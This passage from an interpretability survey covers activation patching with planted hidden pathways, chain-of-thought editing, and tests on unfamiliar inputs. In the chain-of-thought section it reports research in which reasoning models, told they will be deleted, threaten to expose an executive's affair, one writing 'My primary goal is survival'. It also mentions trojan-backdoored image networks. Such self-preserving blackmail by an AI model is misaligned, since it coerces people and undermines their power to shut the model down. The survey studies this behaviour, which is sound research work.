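which is low when the two states are close together and point in the same direction. It is called the counterfactual latent loss. Training changes only the patch, so the model under study stays the same.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On a small artificial dataset, using the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. Patches trained this way also worked better on classes absent from their training. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy on such classes.

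Those results show that DAS can often reach the same accuracy with more natural states, so much of its divergence is avoidable, but they don't establish that the remaining successes use the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell whether a divergence is harmful. The penalty's target may also be unnatural. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural A states sums to 0, so the network would not classify it as A. The penalty also requires natural states with known values of the relevant facts, which are hard to find for anything more complicated than a test task.

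### Planting pathways in language models

To find out which measures detect wrong routes, researchers need examples where they know the route. Liu and Chen (2026), in the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such examples by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

The two main tasks have simple answers. In one, the model reads "The keys near the cabinet" and chooses between "is" and "are". In the other, it reads a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" and chooses between "he" and "she". Each planted unit responds to one direction in the state of a later layer:

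$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Here $x$ is the later layer's input, $u$ is the direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all the test prompts and does not affect the model's normal answers. If a patch raises $u \cdot x$ above $b$, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway. The first adds new units that are normally silent, the second feeds its signal into a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the signal over 64 neurons. The fourth, the in-range kind, uses 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual. The researchers switched off a pathway to find out which patches depended on it. If a successful patch then lost the intended answer, they counted it as a success by the wrong route.

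They first tested measures of how unnatural the patched state is at the patch site. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural state, and local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 closest natural states. They scored each measure by the probability that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen wrong-route success than to a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the task with "he" and "she", both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. On the other task, neither scored above 0.62 in any model.

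Patches that succeeded by the wrong route were thus often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. A researcher who discarded the patches with the greatest divergence might therefore lose genuine successes and keep patches that worked by the wrong route.

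Their own test, hidden-pathway contribution, examines what happens after the patch. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range. The score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median of } |LD| \text{ on natural inputs}}$$

where $LD_{\text{held}}$ is the logit difference with the neurons held in range. A score of 1 means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much of the decision as the typical margin between the two answers. The test needs no labels for right and wrong routes.

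The table shows results for the task with "he" and "she". The last column gives results for a variant that first moves each layer's activity closer to nearby natural activity, in case the combination is unusual.

| Model | New silent units: local-PCA distance | New silent units: neurons held in range | In-range pathway: neurons held in range | In-range pathway: variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
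| Pythia-1.4B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The downstream test scored 0.82 or more on both tasks and in all four models for the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of range. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because holding a silent unit at zero is almost the same operation as switching the planted pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They therefore treat these pathways as a check that the test works and the in-range kind as the real challenge. For the in-range kind, the variant helped in the Pythia models, but no measure was reliable for Qwen on this task.

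The experiments also support the concern that high interchange intervention accuracy does not prove DAS has found the normal mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the "he" and "she" task depended mainly on that pathway. On the "is" and "are" task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in Qwen.

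Grant and colleagues apply their penalty to the patched state itself, whereas in GPT-2 the researchers penalised unnatural activity in later layers. On the "he" and "she" task, this reduced the share of successes that relied on the more visible pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty worked much less well when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways. The researchers have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

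Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to the unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1. With ordinary patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes did so in any model or task. They also tried restricted DAS, which excludes the direction found by ordinary DAS and the main directions in which natural states vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those main directions excluded, none of the 2,232 successes with restricted DAS scored above 1. Some genuine information probably lay outside the excluded directions.

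Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B differed in one setting, the task with "is" and "are". With one main direction excluded, 49 of the 154 successes for restricted DAS (about 32 per cent) scored above 1. With four excluded, 47 of 155 did (30 per cent). All these cases came from patches at the last word of the prompt. They involved neurons that are active on normal inputs but had moved outside their usual range, rather than normally silent neurons.

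Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. Later layers may also compensate when the test holds neurons in range, which can make the decision seem more dependent on unusual activity than it was. Ordinary patching at the same position produced no such cases, so the result casts doubt on restricted DAS in this model more than on patching in general.

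The near-zero rates for ordinary patches suggest that they rarely activate hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural range. The test is much worse at detecting pathways in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught between 80 and 94 per cent of wrong-route successes of the first kind, but at most 2.6 per cent of the second. Natural pathways of the second kind could therefore be common and the test would miss them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt, so it would miss routes through attention heads or other positions.

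## Editing a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each word based on the text so far, so a sentence in the reasoning can affect the answer, but it can also sound like a reason and have no effect. Researchers test whether a sentence affects the answer by changing it and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may not have mattered.

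The method resembles activation patching, but the researcher edits ordinary text instead of internal activations. An edited chain of thought can still be unfamiliar to the model. Unlike a classifier reading a masked review, the model continues writing after the edit, so it may correct the change before it answers.

### Truncation and inserted mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two early tests that edit a model's written reasoning. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the inserted-error test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version written by a second model, and the original model continued from there.

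In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the model's written reasoning, which clearly affected its answer. The model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

Results varied widely between tasks. The model's answers with its full reasoning and with none differed more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues interpreted unchanged answers as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. They cautioned that they had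 no independent way to know the model's real reasoning.

Some later work applies a stricter rule. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues had used strings of dots to check whether extra text alone improves accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, and they suggested that such strings may lie outside the model's training distribution.

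Truncation can also miss the influence of early steps. Suppose the third sentence of a solution sets out a plan, and the ninth does the calculation that the plan requires. A model forced to answer after the third sentence will probably be wrong, so the plan appears useless. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence $S$ and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T$. They then compared the final answers:

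$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with $S$, and $p(A')$ is the distribution without it. The condition $T \not\approx S$ excludes continuations in which the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. On difficult mathematics problems, calculations seemed most important when the researchers made the model answer early, while plans and expressions of uncertainty seemed most important when they let it finish reasoning.

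### Outside sentences and the model's own alternatives

The inserted-error test inserts text that the model might never have written into its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They argue that off-policy edits can make reasoning look less influential than it is, because a model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit.

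Macar and colleagues analysed a fictional scenario in which a language model handles a company's email. The model reads that an executive will delete it at five o'clock and is having an affair. In some runs it threatens to expose him. They used four reasoning models, which were Llama Nemotron Ultra, DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen family. They also used a related scenario about whistleblowing.

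To test whether changing the reasoning could deter the model, the researchers inserted sentences of six types, including doubts, ethical concerns and suggestions of another approach. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models and from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, called on-policy resampling, they stopped the model at the same point and had it generate a batch of possible next sentences. They used a numerical measure of similarity to select the sentences that expressed the intended meaning, then let the model continue.

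Most off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The researchers had chosen the five most influential positions in each chain of thought, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see the model's immediate response. In the cases not included in this table, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

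| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored outside sentences more often than resampled ones, but it did not ignore most of them. In the blackmail scenario, outside sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, so much of the difference in final decisions must arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its earlier plan.

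It is less certain that unfamiliarity causes the difference. The same sentence has the same effect on a language model's continuation whether the model or a researcher wrote it. Resampled sentences must therefore work better because of their wording, which can differ in content as well as in familiarity. In one example, the model speculates that the executive's lover has his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." This criticises the plan under consideration, whereas a stock sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything.

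Macar and colleagues tried to improve the outside sentences by having an AI agent write them with access to the model's word probabilities, but the sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers conclude that matching the model's own distribution matters more than making each word probable. Another possible explanation is that the resampled sentences were more relevant.

The comparison was less clear on mathematics problems. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.3 per cent for resampled ones, but resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Their evidence for resampling is therefore strongest for open-ended decisions, though it comes from a small number of scenarios.

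### Models that recover from edits

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited reasoning in order to measure how well models recover. They tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model could solve. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain of thought, then generated eight continuations. A model passed if at least five of the eight gave the right answer.

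The table lists the edits and the average change in the length of the reasoning for QwQ-32B, one of the larger models.

| Edit | Intended as | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step from another model | Harmless | +8% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | Harmless | −44% |
| Unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | Noise | +167% |
| Random characters | Noise | +6% |
| Wrong next step | Misleading | +16% |
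| Invented mathematical fact | Misleading | +18% |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | Misleading | +35% |

Most models almost always recovered from edits to their written reasoning, even when the edits introduced wrong steps or invented facts. The smallest model did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the meaning.

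Expressions of doubt may explain both results. About 15 per cent of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. After most edits, this share rose sharply, with the models often writing "Wait", and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed many of these expressions, and the models then continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8 per cent of sentences. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after an edit in the logic problems, recovery generally improved. The largest average gain, 20.5 percentage points, came when the edit had inserted reasoning on another topic early on.

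In one example, a model wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then decided that the step was right. The model may have recognised that the step was not its own, but a direct test found little ability to do this. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four open models whether someone had altered their reasoning. Accuracy was at chance without a warning and usually only modestly above chance with one. The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

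When Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and asked which one, the models identified an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time. They almost never identified a paraphrased or deleted step. When a model writes "Wait", it is therefore more likely to be reacting to something odd or wrong in the content than to the fact that someone else wrote it.

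### What an unchanged answer shows

Suppose that in the television question the model had noticed the altered figure, written "Wait, the question says 24 per cent", and answered 7.2 per cent. The answer would be the same as before the edit, but that would not show that the original calculation had no influence, because the model would have redone the calculation and its answer would depend on the second version.

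The high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found are good evidence of robustness but weak evidence that the replaced steps were unimportant. The model's context still contained the problem and, for every edit except the paraphrase, all the earlier reasoning. The researchers had also selected problems that the models could solve, so the models could usually recover from the edits.

Researchers can learn more from an edit by examining the text that follows it as well as the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between continuations that silently bypass an inserted error, those that correct it, and those that carry it through to a wrong answer. Models corrected the error in 27 per cent of continuations. The paper therefore argues that the edits are "not simply out-of-distribution noise" that models ignore. This is a fair argument against dismissing all such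 tests, but a correction doesn't show how much the original sentence mattered.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a score. Han, Lee and Do began the reasoning of 12 open models with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. To count as faithful, a model had to explain any change of position, and the inserted argument had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. About half the results failed, mostly because a model changed its position without explaining why. Because of the second requirement, a model also fails if it identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, even though its written reasoning may describe exactly what it did.

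A changed answer is more informative, particularly when the new answer follows from the edit. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot and writes a short chain of thought before each set of movements. In one trial, the instruction was to turn on the stove. The researchers replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" in the reasoning, and the robot picked up the box. Edits like this lowered the model's success rate by 20.8 percentage points.

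They also did the reverse, giving the model an instruction that named the wrong object but inserting the reasoning it would have written for the right one. This raised success by 47.8 points compared with letting it reason from the wrong instruction. One likely reason outside edits can have such large effects is that DeepThinkVLA produces ten movements in a single step straight after its reasoning, so it has no opportunity to write a correction.

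### What resampling leaves out

Resampling avoids implausible sentences, but a model may still express a removed idea later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes very little, with a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 0.001 to 0.003, while plans to threaten the executive had more influence. For two equally likely outcomes, a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points.

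This is useful evidence that the statements about survival are not the reason for the blackmail, although Macar and colleagues do not consider it definitive. The comparison uses only continuations in which the idea never returns, and these may differ in other ways. For example, a model that soon accepts its deletion has less reason to mention survival again, so the missing sentence may be a result of the decision instead of its cause.

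Resampling also measures only what a sentence adds to the text before it, much as the conditional average does for a column in a table. In a separate experiment on job applications, Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a rejection but had very little effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. A small effect for one sentence does not mean the chain of thought as a whole was unimportant.

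Written reasoning can have a large effect on a model's answer and still be an incomplete explanation of it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasing amounts of this text into prompts without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the text influenced the answer without disclosing that the hint had biased the reasoning.

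The method requires a lot of computation. The chains of thought that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would require more than 14,000 runs for one answer. The method also tests only alternatives that the model is reasonably likely to produce. If a model writes a sentence questioning its plan at a certain point in one run out of a thousand, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of 100 samples will include such a sentence. To find out how the model would continue after that sentence, a researcher must either generate many more samples or write the sentence by hand.

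## The case for testing on unfamiliar inputs on purpose

Resampling, conditional averages and matched prompts are all meant to keep a test close to what a network normally receives. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim. Many different networks can give the same outputs on familiar inputs, so an explanation that fits only those inputs may describe the data rather than the network. On this view, an explanation should also predict what the network does with new kinds of input.

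In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, meaning each closing bracket matched an earlier opening one. Every invalid string failed on both counts. A network could therefore label these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

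Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as a network that only counts brackets would, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them. Another 18 accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others. The explanation "this network checks that the brackets match" fits the outputs of all 270 networks on familiar strings, but it is wrong about many of the networks.

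### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT's final layer with 624,712 sentences taken from questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels.

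Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date, and in the novels, to sentences that described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

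Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained the top sentences for a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets but only 14 per cent of the random ones. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, produced patterns in 82 per cent of cases, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

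Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT's internal states are arranged. Sentences from each source mostly occupy their own region, and sentences that are close together tend to have similar meanings. The ten most extreme sentences in any direction are often close together and therefore share a theme.

The researchers also found some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but chance alone would have produced almost none.

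These sentences were ordinary for BERT, which was originally trained on Wikipedia and novels, so the illusion can arise inside the training distribution when a researcher looks at only one part of it. The finding therefore supports testing on varied inputs more than testing on unfamiliar ones. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict one particular next word, and tries to avoid the illusion by using prompts from a large mixed collection of text. Each set of prompts came from at least two parts of the collection, which is only modest variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

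### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal states vary most. They usually check that the simplified version behaves like the original on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also does so on unfamiliar ones.

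Researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in text with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The networks were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfect on new arrangements, and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier bracket the second layer attends to, keeping only four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's, even though the original still performed well.

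The simplified states seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original model needed to handle new arrangements. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a smaller example of such a loss. When the researchers kept only two dimensions of a network's states, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

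A simplification can also lead engineers who rely on it to overestimate the real network. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested inputs.

The results were more mixed for larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect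 in a large language model is unknown.

Sparse autoencoders may fail in a similar way, because they learn their features, a set of directions called a dictionary, from familiar inputs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new inputs rotate the main directions of the network's states away from those of the dictionary. They define a "faithfulness gap",

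$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects a state onto the main directions for the new inputs, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects it onto the dictionary's main directions, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the extra information lost in the projection is at least one constant times $\Delta^2$ and at most another.

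For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, and its average squared size is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. A dictionary with a single direction, along the larger axis, misses 1 out of a total of 10. If the axes are rotated by 30 degrees for new inputs, the same dictionary misses $1 + 8\sin^2 30° = 3$ out of 10.

Lim and colleagues correct the dictionary by rotating it to fit the new states, and report that this matches or beats full retraining in tests of causal faithfulness. The method leaves each feature's activation unchanged, but they warn that the feature's meaning may still change. Because the method needs a sample of the new inputs, it can update an explanation after conditions change but cannot show that the original explanation would have predicted the change.

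### Explanations that make predictions

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that fully understanding a model might let researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but says that detecting failures on such data in advance is still difficult. Li and colleagues tried to detect failures in advance in their bracket networks, using only what they could observe on familiar strings.

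Researchers expected a network that checks nesting to have an attention head that picks out positions where there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68 per cent had the head. A similar approach also worked on 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, but with more false positives.

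On networks set aside for testing, the number of layers and the training settings predicted the rule better than the head did, scoring 0.95 against 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But on combinations of settings that the predictor had not seen, the head scored 0.73 and the settings alone scored 0.54. The head therefore provides information about a network beyond its settings.

A good prediction did not prove that the head carried out the rule. Li and colleagues removed the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but behaviour on the new strings changed substantially. Networks with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely without the pattern, so the heads had interfered with the rule even though they were a sign of it. Testing the ablation only on familiar strings would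 have missed this, because its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the new strings.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success with mechanisms that do affect the output. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly. One task is to determine whether an item's cost falls between two given prices, and the unfamiliar version changes the currency format, for example from dollars to lira.

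The researchers first used DAS on familiar prompts to find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For each new prompt, they copied that part of the model's internal state into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the answers changed as they should. When the answers did, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was correct. With the changed currency format, this method scored 0.856 on the same scale, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence.

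Their method did best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings across five tasks. It was weaker where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. The method needs the model's internal state on the new prompt, so it is better suited to flagging doubtful answers as they arise than to forecasting failures before anyone uses the model.

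### Saliency maps and planted faults

A saliency map makes no such prediction. It displays an image's attribution scores as a picture, showing which parts of that one input influenced one output. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that these maps therefore do little to extend our understanding far beyond familiar inputs. He argues that engineers could often learn as much by checking how the network handles a set of test examples and noticing what its failures have in common. He knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

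Casper wants researchers to measure whether a tool helps engineers do something useful, such as find a fault or construct an input that makes the network fail. He and his colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks with planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. They compared each method's map with the trigger's true location, pixel by pixel. All but one were almost always less accurate than a blank map.

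Casper acknowledges that this comparison is harsh, because a map can help someone notice a trigger without covering it exactly. He also cites one case in which attributions helped people find new failures. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues used them to show people which words to change to fool a text classifier, but the work took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to existing examples.

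Casper's argument is convincing for a single map, but an engineer can use many maps to form a hypothesis and then test it on new images. For example, maps that keep highlighting the sky suggest that a bird classifier relies on the background. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created this fault deliberately by placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds with no animals, and it assigned 97 per cent of them to the expected class.

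Researchers tested attribution methods on four kinds of fault. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether to recommend each network for sale.

| Fault | What the maps showed | How people judged the network |
|---|---|---|
| Background reveals the class | Emphasis on the background | Unsure, and some still recommended it |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Nearly the same maps as with correct labels | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
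| Some parameters reset to starting values | Little change for some methods | Rejected it because of its predictions |
| Images from outside the training distribution | Maps that often looked normal | Rejected it because of its predictions |

For the last fault, the researchers took pictures of clothing and compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. With integrated gradients, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.67 to 0.70, where 1 means identical, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was almost zero. Someone glancing at the map of a shoe would have had little warning that the network had been trained only on digits.

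This makes saliency maps a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does not prove that the maps were unfaithful. A digit classifier may respond to the outline of a shoe, and a correct map would then show that outline. The participants relied on the network's nonsensical label, which was a much clearer sign that the input was unfamiliar.

### Measuring importance or observing behaviour

Researchers use unfamiliar inputs for two purposes, which people in this debate often confuse. One is to measure what mattered in an original input by altering it, as in a deletion test. A tester masks "cold" to learn how much the word contributed to the verdict on the soup review, not to study how the model handles reviews that contain mask tokens. The other purpose is to learn how a model behaves on the unfamiliar inputs themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, tested badly nested strings because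 they wanted to know what their networks do with them.

A tester who only wants to know how the network responds to a strange input can find out by running the network on it. This avoids the main difficulty with deletion tests, which is separating the effect of the filler from the effect of the missing evidence.

When Jain and colleagues covered half of a photograph with black squares, ResNet-50 labeled it "crossword puzzle". This label is poor evidence about which parts of the original photograph influenced its classification, but very good evidence that the network can't reliably classify photographs with black squares, which would matter to someone whose camera has a failing sensor.

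Hase and colleagues object to the influence of the random seed, which is a reason to distrust an importance score. But anyone about to use a particular network needs to know how that network turned out. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting values or the order of the training examples shifted the bracket networks' accuracy on new strings by more than 90 percentage points, a difference that tests on familiar strings did not reveal.

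A bank might want to know how its model responds to an impossible record, such as a nine-year-old with 20 years of employment, if a clerk could enter one by mistake or a fraudster could submit one. But such records are a doubtful way to separate the effects of correlated columns, such as age and years of employment.

The distinction also limits what tests on new inputs can show about familiar ones. The 18 networks that judged badly nested strings by their first bracket cannot have relied on this rule in training, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar strings. A correct explanation of how these networks handle familiar strings would therefore fail to predict their behaviour on new ones. This failure would show that the explanation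 has a limited range, but not that it was wrong about the familiar strings.

### Declaring the range

An explanation cannot be expected to hold for every possible input, because a description that did could be as complicated as the network itself. Friedman and colleagues did not require this, and chose new inputs on which a network could be expected to do reasonably well. An explanation therefore needs a declared range of inputs for which it is supposed to hold. Li and colleagues compare this range to the tolerances of an engineering instrument, which specify the conditions under which the instrument may fail.

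An explanation that is false in general can be acceptable if it is limited to a narrow range of inputs. For example, "Neuron 221 responds to questions about the meaning of songs" is wrong as a general claim about BERT, but it may be a fair description of the neuron's strongest responses to Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction "dataset-level" if it has a consistent meaning only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.

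Developers should declare the range of inputs before testing. Otherwise, they could abuse their freedom to choose the range by leaving out every failure after seeing the results. The range should include the unusual inputs that the network is likely to receive in use. For example, a lender that must give reasons to every refused applicant could not exclude people with uncommon employment histories.

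Testers can then check the explanation on both sides of the boundary. For example, Friedman and colleagues' results indicate that the bracket network that attends to one bracket at a time is a good stand-in for the original on both familiar and new arrangements up to ten levels deep. On deeper nesting, it makes slightly fewer mistakes than the original.

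## Choosing a test for a network in use

A bank that already uses a network to decide loan applications has fewer tests to choose from than a developer still building one, because the weights (the parameters learned in training) of the bank's network are fixed.

The bank may let an outside auditor submit records and read the scores but withhold the weights and the training data. If the network returns only "approve" or "refuse", the auditor can't measure a drop in confidence and can detect an effect only when a change to the record reverses the decision.

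Without the training data, the auditor has to estimate which inputs are unfamiliar to the network. A sample of recent applications is a reasonable guide, since a combination of features that never occurs among thousands of applicants is probably unrealistic. But the network may have been trained on applications from five years ago, so self-employed drivers, for example, could be common in the sample and almost absent from the training data.

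The network's real inputs also drift, and explanations can change with them. Suppose a network deducts one point for every percentage point of income that an applicant spends on debt, and an attribution uses the average applicant as its baseline. For an applicant who spends 45 per cent, the method attributes a 15-point deduction to debt if the average is 30 per cent, but only a 5-point deduction if the average later rises to 40 per cent. The explanation changes even though the network and the application stay the same, so a report should give the dates of the records used for comparison.

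### Which tests can still run

| Test | What the tester needs | Network that the result describes |
|---|---|---|
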